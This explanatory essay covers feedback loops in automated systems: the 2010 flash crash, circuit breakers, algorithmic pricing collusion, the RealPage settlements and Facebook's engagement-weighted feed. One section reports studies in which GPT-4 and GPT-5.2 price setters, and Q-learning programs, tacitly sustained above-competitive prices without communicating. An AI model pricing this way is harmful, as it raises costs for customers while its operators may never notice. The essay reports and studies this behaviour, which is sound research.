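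Stop orders from small investors kept adding sales. For some orders to sell at the best available price, the only bids left were stub quotes, unrealistic placeholder prices that dealers posted to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in sound companies sold for a cent, while a few buyers paid $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

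### The loop in the 9% rule

Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This is reasonable when heavy trading reflects many willing buyers, but it fails when traders resell the same few contracts to one another, because each resale adds to volume and makes the program sell faster. Kyle describes this loop in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* and says it probably increased the order's temporary effect on the price.

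The size of the loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose that other business produces B contracts of trading a minute, and that every contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume V in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09k × V(t − 1),

so the gain is 0.09k. The table shows where volume settles if B is 10,000, with invented values of k.

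| Times each contract changes hands | Gain | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 11,000 | 990 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | 0.54 | 21,700 | 1,960 | 38 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |

If each contract changes hands 12 times, the gain is above 1 and the selling accelerates until the order runs out. The real value of k is hard to estimate from the trading figures because the high-frequency traders were also reselling contracts from other sellers. But the day's volume clearly affected how fast the order sold. At the average pace of the previous three days, about 5,900 E-minis a minute, the 9% rule would have taken well over two hours to sell 75,000.

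The fall in prices before 2:45 depended on the shortage of buyers at least as much as on the pace of the program's selling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or about 2,700 a minute. Following the same rule, it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. The market absorbed this faster selling because buyers had come back.

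### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days, none with an official label such as "market maker", so the economists sorted them by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it met three conditions on 3 to 5 May:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on one or more of the days;
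- its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume;
- its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of its volume from where it ended.

They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers. An account kept its label on 6 May regardless of how it traded that day, so the crash could not affect who belonged to each group. They also classified an account as a long-term buyer or seller if it ended the day with a position equal to at least 15% of its volume.

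The intermediaries could hold little of what others were selling. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The High Frequency Traders held at most about 4,000 and the Market Makers 1,500. In the 13 minutes before the halt, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who could take larger positions bought most of the difference, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time.

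To see whether the intermediaries behaved differently during the crash, the economists related the change in each group's stock in a given second to price changes in that second and the 20 before it:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t − 1) + δy(t − 1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t − 1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t − 20) + error.

Here y is the group's stock of contracts, p is the price, and Δ is the change over one second. The coefficient β₀ shows whether a group buys or sells as the price rises. On the three earlier days it was positive for High Frequency Traders, who tended to buy during the same second that the price rose and sell during the same second that it fell. It was negative for Market Makers, as expected of dealers who buy from impatient sellers.

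The economists then let every coefficient differ during the fall in prices. Only one coefficient for High Frequency Traders changed significantly, and a joint test found no significant change in their overall pattern, though the Market Makers' pattern did change. So the fastest and busiest traders had not panicked, and nothing suggests their programs had broken down. Even on quiet days these programs held small inventories and sold as prices fell, so a firm that checked its program for faults that evening might well have found none.

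Some of that ordinary behaviour already hurt slower traders. From 3 to 5 May, High Frequency Traders made 34% of all sales to buyers already waiting at the best price, and 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before that price dropped a step. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits "stale quote sniping", in which fast traders trade at a slower trader's quoted price before that trader can update it. When there are plenty of other buyers, the slower trader loses only a little money. On 6 May, the same behaviour used up offers to buy that nobody was replacing.

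Finding no significant change over 13 minutes doesn't prove that there was none, and several of the High Frequency Traders' coefficients did change during the recovery. The records also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the study could not have detected fast traders cancelling many of their offers to buy while trading in the usual pattern. The study is not independent confirmation of the official report, because the report drew on an early version of the paper and several of the economists had worked for the CFTC.

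### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which ran the futures market, objected to the blame placed on the large order. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while the order was being filled. It described the sales as genuine hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. Waddell & Reed made a similar defence, saying it believed it was one of 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off (statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

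Net sales are a better measure of the order's importance than share of volume, which counts a contract ten times if it changes hands ten times. Long-term sellers as a group sold just over 80,000 contracts net before the halt, and the program accounted for about 35,000 of them. It was by far the largest known seller, but other sellers accounted for more than half of the total.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far an order of this size should have moved prices. Their formula is based on about 400,000 orders in individual shares, adjusted for the much faster pace of trading in the market as a whole. It predicts a fall of 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%. For 1987, the same formula attributes about half of the crash to portfolio insurance. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of the selling in 2010 may have magnified its effect.

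If an amplifying loop caused the whole gap between 0.61% and 5.12%, its gain would have been 1 − 0.61/5.12, or about 0.88. The true gain was probably lower, because many other sellers had their own reasons to sell. The order seems to have pushed an already fragile market rather than caused the crash by itself.

Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets failed. American shares trade on about a dozen exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally link these to one another and to the futures market, so someone selling in one place indirectly reaches buyers everywhere. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke shortly before the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. At one point a trader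 could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 companies. The large seller lost money because of this gap, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the crash cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or up to 5.6% of the value of its order.

This seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares. Arbitrage firms told investigators that they were buying E-minis and selling shares throughout the steepest part of the fall. Both accounts could be right if arbitrage was still spreading the fall but had become too slow or too small to bring enough new buyers to the futures market.

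Researchers disagreed about how the seller's program executed the order. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program had only posted offers for buyers to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London futures trader, on American charges that included manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, he was accused of spoofing by placing large sell orders that he never meant to fulfil. Other traders and their programs treat such orders as a sign that prices are about to fall, so they sell. The spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels his own orders before anyone can accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in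 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the trading in much finer detail than the official report had. They accepted that he had been spoofing but thought it highly unlikely that this had caused the crash, and believed it could have happened without him. They blamed the state of the market and the way the large order was carried out, much as the investigators had. They also found that reports of some trades reached the market up to 90 seconds late, a delay long enough to cover the E-mini's final plunge and the start of its recovery.

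To the extent that Sarao contributed, the crash is a weaker example of harm without intent, since he was deliberately deceiving other traders. But he wanted small price movements he could trade on, and his scheme didn't require a market-wide crash and wasn't obviously going to cause one. Waddell & Reed didn't want a crash either, though its staff chose to leave price and time out of the program's instructions. A simple price limit would have stopped the selling early.

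### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow classed nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled.

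Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it had closed. They misread what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Each fault was manageable alone. He concluded that adding safety devices might not help much, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

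The flash crash fits this theory well. Nobody had planned the link between other traders' resales and the pace of Waddell & Reed's order, and it was hard to see from outside because the exchange does not reveal who is trading. The E-mini fell its last 1.7% in about 15 seconds, too little time for a telephone call. Safety devices also contributed. The pauses that protected individual dealers from bad data removed buyers from the share market all at once, and stop orders meant to limit investors' losses led some of them to sell shares for a cent each.

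Perrow's theory fits the crash less well on the question of failure. His accidents begin with parts that break or people who make mistakes, whereas the main programs in the futures market did what their owners had set them to do. The late trade reports came closest to a component failure. The crash therefore suggests a slightly more worrying possibility than Perrow's, that an accident can happen even when the parts work as intended.

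The theory is also too vague to predict much. It has no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so after any accident people can say that the system had enough of both. Two other single-day E-mini sales in the year before the crash were at least as large, and neither caused a crash. No one could have identified the dangerous sale just from knowing that the market was complex and tightly coupled.

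Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, people close to the problem need freedom to investigate, but a tightly coupled system needs a fast, central response. The five-second halt suggests a partial solution, because the exchange's computer stopped everyone at once and gave individual traders and programs a moment to reassess prices. This loosened the coupling without requiring anyone to understand the whole system. However, a single recovery can't show what would have happened without the halt.

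### Circuit breakers and price bands

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt share trading on 6 May because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a volatile share, but orders could go to other exchanges that were still trading it normally. Two weeks later, the chairman of the SEC described a plan to pause trading in an individual share if its price moved too far.

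The first circuit breaker for individual stocks, introduced in June 2010, stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. It took effect only after a bad trade had happened, so one mistaken order could halt a healthy market. In 2013 exchanges began to replace it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which rejects trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the market remains stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned stub quotes and tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

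The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent American shares down sharply at the opening. The SEC later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Some of these funds fell by more than 30%, much further than the shares they owned. Normally arbitrageurs would have closed the gap by buying the fund and selling the shares it held. But this was too risky because many of those shares had not yet opened for trading, others had paused, and a fund might pause again soon after it reopened. The bands prevented trades at a cent, but they also helped to disable arbitrage, which normally acts as a damping loop. Exchanges later changed their procedures for reopening a security after a halt.

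A few months later, a circuit breaker in China created an amplifying loop. From the start of January 2016, the country's stock exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. Investors had a reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended, because if they waited even a few minutes they might be unable to sell until the next day. On both 4 and 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of the restart. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Part of the problem was that the two limits were so close together.

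The revised American circuit breaker first stopped the whole market in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as COVID-19 spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, with nothing like the one-cent sales of 2010. But prices did not necessarily recover, and the S&P 500 ended 16 March down 12%. Investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less, and a pause cannot reverse a fall caused by bad news. At most it can stop the selling from feeding on itself. It is hard to know how much the pauses did this, because there was no similar market without a breaker to compare it with.

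In April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% one day and 6.0% the next. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because it measures each fall from the previous day's close, and neither day's fall reached 7%. This was arguably the right result, because investors had a night between the two falls to think about the news. But a feedback loop that runs over days or weeks could do a lot of damage without reaching a daily limit.

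## Pricing and trading programs that learn to avoid competing

The programs in the flash crash followed rules that people had written, and the damage was visible within minutes. Programs that learn from experience can do harm more slowly. A program set only to maximise its owner's profit may learn to keep its price high instead of competing for a rival's customers. If the rival's program learns the same thing, prices stay above the competitive level without the sellers agreeing or communicating, which is called tacit collusion. Customers may not notice, and the sellers have little reason to look for a fault.

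### Why undercutting may not pay

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and both sellers set their prices at the same moment in every period. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how different they are, and the final 1 for customers who buy nothing. A seller loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when its rival does. Its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, which works out as follows.

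| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could increase that period's profit by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both businesses would charge. If the sellers competed only once, they could not sustain high prices, because either could earn more by undercutting the other. When they compete repeatedly, the rival can respond by cutting its own price. Undercutting raises a seller's profit by 0.075 once, but a single later period at the competitive price lowers its profit by 0.114. A seller that expects this response therefore earns more by keeping its price high.

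Managers can work this out, though economists have generally thought that people would struggle to maintain such an arrangement without talking to one another. Calvano and his co-authors asked whether programs could learn it by trial and error.

### How Q-learning works

They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that have paid off and drops those that have not. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing the best-looking price from then on. After each period the program updates one entry:

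new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that follows, and "best Q(s′)" is the highest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor δ makes later profits count for slightly less, and the learning rate α sets how much one new result changes the estimate. In the main experiment, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15.

Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 per period. Continuing for ever is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.95), or 6.40. Suppose the entry for undercutting also happens to be 6.40. The program tries it and earns 0.35, but the rival then cuts its price, and the best entry in the new situation is only 6.15. The bracket comes to 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.15, or 6.19, so the entry for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.19, or 6.37. Undercutting now looks worse than charging 1.78, even though it raised profit in the period when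 the program tried it. (The entries are invented.)

The program treats the rival's last price as part of the situation, and it has recorded that some prices tend to lead to less profitable situations. This can make it behave as if it feared retaliation, although the table contains nothing about the rival's plans and the process falls well short of deliberate agency.

To fill in the table, the program must sometimes try prices that look bad. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), so it experiments constantly at first and then less and less. With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, the program still chose at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million.

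### The forced price cut

Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome by

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

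which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, and average Δ lay between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 for each seller.

The researchers did not treat high profits alone as proof of collusion, because two programs that had simply learned badly might also charge too much. They used the word only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. To test for such a scheme, they took each trained pair and forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let it choose freely again.

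When one program was forced to cut its price, the other on average cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering, which would not be expected of a system merely drifting back to its resting point.

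Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment useful. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. When the economists lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, Δ fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. The programs could therefore learn to compete when competing was the only sensible strategy.

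Collusion weakened but did not disappear in more complex markets. Δ was 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and between 70% and 80% when demand changed at random. The largest obstacle was a seller that entered and left the market at random, which brought Δ below 60% and made punishments so mild that a fair number of price cuts were profitable.

### Slow training, too little experimenting and identical programs

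With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take eight years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one partner doesn't transfer well to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners and switched off experimentation, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

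Abada and Lambin raised a second objection in 2023, arguing that programs reach high prices because they experiment too little, rather than because they are sophisticated. The review cites later work in which Q-learning programs that experimented often enough did not collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) helps explain this. It proves that when experimentation is limited, high prices emerge with at least a certain probability, for any number of sellers and any finite list of prices. It also gives conditions under which high prices last. Once experimentation ends, the programs lock in whatever prices they have reached.

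But too little experimentation cannot fully explain the original result, because Δ tended to be higher when experimentation faded more slowly, within the range that Calvano and colleagues tested. Whether the programs eventually stop experimenting may matter more. A firm has good reason to let them stop, since random prices cost it money.

Most of the simulations also paired identical programs. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test that paired a Q-learning program with a faster-learning program that used a neural network instead of a table. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. Two of the faster programs learned to collude with each other sooner than two Q-learning programs did, but ended up earning less. These results partly answer the objection that programs take too long to learn to collude, but they strengthen the objection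 that the simulations relied on similar programs.

There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Some other learning methods provably lead to competitive prices in repeated price competition, so whether programs learn to charge high prices depends on the method and its settings. The people who choose these probably do so without thinking about collusion.

### Language models as price setters

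A firm can use a language model to set prices without first training it to do so. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into almost the same two-seller market. A separate copy of the model set each seller's price in each period. Each copy received its seller's costs, up to 100 periods of prices and results, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperating or retaliating. The copies could not exchange messages, and neither had information about what kind of competitor it faced.

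The economists compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. In the first, they repeated that profit was the main goal. In the second, they encouraged riskier experiments and noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The first led to even higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level, a result that a shopkeeper choosing between the two versions would have had no reason to expect.

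In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated their test of the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged about 1.79. So the result was not specific to one early model, although the same team ran both tests in the same simple market. The result also held when demand changed randomly and when the products differed in quality. When one seller used the first version and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the seller with the second version undercut its rival and earned more. This partly answers the objection about identical programs, but both sellers were still using GPT-4.

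The written notes pointed to a possible cause, as they contained warnings about price wars more often under the first version of the instructions. A model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain its actions, so the economists tested the link. They returned to an early point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount, which suggests that the content of the sentence mattered, not just the loss of the original notes. Both effects were small compared with the gap between 1.47 and 1.79, however, and only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war.

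The evidence of punishment is also weaker than for Q-learning. Under the first version, when one seller's price was lower by 0.10, the other's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower on average. If sellers responded to larger cuts in the same proportion, undercutting would have been profitable. The models may have kept prices high because they tended to avoid price wars in general, perhaps because of business advice in their training data, rather than because either had learned that the other would retaliate. Fish and colleagues say they don't know where in the training this tendency comes from.

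*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related pattern in a market where sellers choose how much of several goods to supply. The models divided up the market, each concentrating on different goods. All these markets are much simpler than real ones, but Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not, which might reassure a cautious seller.

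### Traders that collude by threat or by mistake

In financial markets, programs can interact millions of times within days, so slow learning is less of an obstacle. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated several traders who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. If they compete, each trades heavily on this knowledge, which moves the price towards the true value and leaves them less combined profit than if they all traded lightly. Each trader used its own Q-learning program, which had access to past prices but not to the other programs' trades. The programs learned to trade lightly in two different ways.

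The first route resembles the one in the pricing study. Early on, the programs trade aggressively against one another and their profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that trading lightly earns more after a period of moderate price movement. When they all trade lightly, the price again moves only moderately, so they continue to trade lightly, and this loop sustains the collusion. After a large price movement, they switch to aggressive trading for a while, which acts as a punishment. The route works only if the programs can tell fairly clearly from the price how the others have traded, so it fails when outsiders do a lot of random buying and selling.

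In markets with more random trading, the programs collude because they learn badly. If a program buys aggressively just as outsiders happen to be buying too, it pays a high price and makes a large loss. It then lowers its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading is and rarely tries it again, so it never gathers the evidence that it was just unlucky. If the outsiders happen to be selling, the program makes a large profit and raises its estimate. It then repeats the action, and further results correct the overestimate. Because only the underestimates persist, every program becomes too reluctant to trade aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity" and the first route "artificial intelligence".

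The distinction matters for preventing collusion because making prices noisier would disrupt the learned threat but strengthen the learning bias. In both cases, prices reflect the value of assets less accurately and the market is less liquid. These results come from simulations with one learning method, in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in July 2025.

Pricing programs can also make errors that raise profits. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies a common procedure in which a seller estimates demand from its own sales records and then sets the price that looks best. The estimate can be wrong if it leaves out a rival's prices. Suppose a 10% price cut would normally raise sales by 20%, but the rival cuts its price at the same time and sales rise by only 5%. The program then underestimates how much customers respond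 to price, so it charges more. If the rival's program makes the same mistake, both prices can settle above the competitive level without any threat or punishment.

Writers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word for programs that have no agreement or intent. Calvano and colleagues would not count simple mistakes as collusion, because firms would soon drop programs that fail to maximise profit. That argument is less convincing when the mistakes are profitable. A manager who judges a program by its results will see healthy profits and may never learn that a lower price would have earned the firm more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites another reply, that high prices hurt customers whatever strategy lies behind them. This is right about the harm, but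 a court deciding whether anyone broke the law still needs to know how the prices came about.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software. They identified likely users by looking for structural breaks, or sudden and lasting changes, in measures of a station's pricing that tend to reveal algorithmic pricing. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software spread, which supports the method, though it must have misclassified some stations.

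Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station may adopt the software when its profits are about to change for some other reason. The economists therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. These national decisions affect whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions. The method would still fail if headquarters introduced the software together with another change that raised margins, such as a new pricing policy.

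An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors put the average increase in margins at 9%, and found it only at stations with local competitors. A margin is what remains of the price after costs, so if it made up a tenth of the price, a 9% increase would add just under 1% to what drivers paid. The results for places with exactly two stations were more striking:

| Stations using the software | Change in the local margin |
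|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | Up 28% |

The software did not raise margins for stations with no competitors or for stations whose competitors had not adopted it. Both should have benefited if the software raised margins only by predicting demand better. The pattern fits programs that soften competition when they price against each other. This evidence is indirect, because the economists could not see inside the software. They could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts, made the kind of mistake described above, or followed a rule that a person had written.

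They also could not tell whether competing stations had bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) raises the possibility of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common software company instead of directly. A hub can make its customers alike, as the hedge funds of August 2007 were in using similar models, but it can also pass information between them.

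### RealPage and the law

American tenants and law enforcers have accused RealPage of being such a hub. The company sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. According to the plaintiffs, landlords supplied confidential data about their buildings, and RealPage used the combined data to recommend rents to competing landlords. People designed the system to take in the data and landlords chose to supply it, so this was not something a program discovered by trial and error. No court has decided whether it amounted to an illegal conspiracy.

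The US Department of Justice settled with RealPage in November 2025. The agreement bars the company from marketing software that uses competitors' sensitive information that is less than a year old or relates to active leases (Mondaq, *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*). RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor, but it admitted no liability. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the agreement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

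Landlords have made their own settlements. In November 2025, Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using software that sets rents from competitors' sensitive data. In June 2026, LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states the same amount, according to Atkins (2026), in *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced larger settlements in July, worth $359.9 million, for people who had rented in buildings covered by the software since October 2018. The defendants denied wrongdoing. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court had approved the deal.

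California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on algorithmic pricing. According to Mondaq, California's law bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. That addresses the conduct alleged against RealPage, but probably not the programs in the simulations. Those programs needed only their rivals' public prices, and they didn't share private data or conspire. American antitrust law mostly targets agreements, and two sellers whose programs independently learn to avoid competing may never have made one.

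Officials have begun to put more responsibility on the firms that use such software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Department of Justice, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech does not change the law, and a firm that asks how its program works may get no clear answer. Calvano and colleagues point out that investigators can demand a copy of the program and test it in a simulated market, which they could not do with a sales manager. In principle, they could force a price cut and see how the program responds.

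## Facebook's feed: the 2018 ranking change and the violence in Myanmar

Facebook's employees decided how many points the feed should give to a like, a comment or an angry face, whereas pricing programs can settle on high prices that nobody at the firm asked for. Leaked documents record Facebook's employees arguing for years about the results of this scoring.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In January 2018, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, changed how its News Feed ranked posts. Accounts of Facebook's harms often conflate the two events, but the ranking change can't explain a campaign that began before it. But the feed favoured posts that drew responses even before the change, so its ranking could have contributed to the violence.

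### Why Facebook changed its formula

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and personal posts kept declining, as they had for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a fear inside the company that users might eventually leave altogether. Staff never fully worked out the cause, though they suspected that video and other professionally made material was part of it.

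Facebook's remedy was a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritize posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. Facebook said less in public about wanting to stop the decline in comments and posts.

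Staff had little more than a month to set the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 on how they did it. Staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of response they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post afterwards. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what kept them posting. The two could differ. For example, many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet some reshares earned the maximum number of points.

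A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols, so a cruel comment could score as high as a kind one. The company could multiply the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

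The table applies these weights to two posts, with invented chances that a user will respond in each way.

| Response | Points | Family photograph: chance | Expected points | Angry political post: chance | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
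| Total | | | 0.70 | | 1.34 |

The photograph gets more than twice as many responses, but the political post scores nearly twice as high. Most of the difference comes from comments. If the responses to the political post came only from strangers, its score would fall to 0.40 and the photograph would score higher. Responses from friends would count in full even if the friends were quarrelling. The real software was much more complicated and used over 10,000 signals to make its predictions.

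Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 200 people who see a post reshare it, and that the feed shows each reshare to 150 more people. The gain is 0.75, so the post eventually reaches four times its original audience. If a higher ranking raises the 150 to 180, the gain is 0.9 and the post reaches ten times its original audience. A modest boost could therefore greatly extend the reach of posts that already spread well, and Facebook's researchers found that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent material.

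### Publishers and political parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on animals and self-care. He said his staff felt pressure to produce bad material or do poorly.

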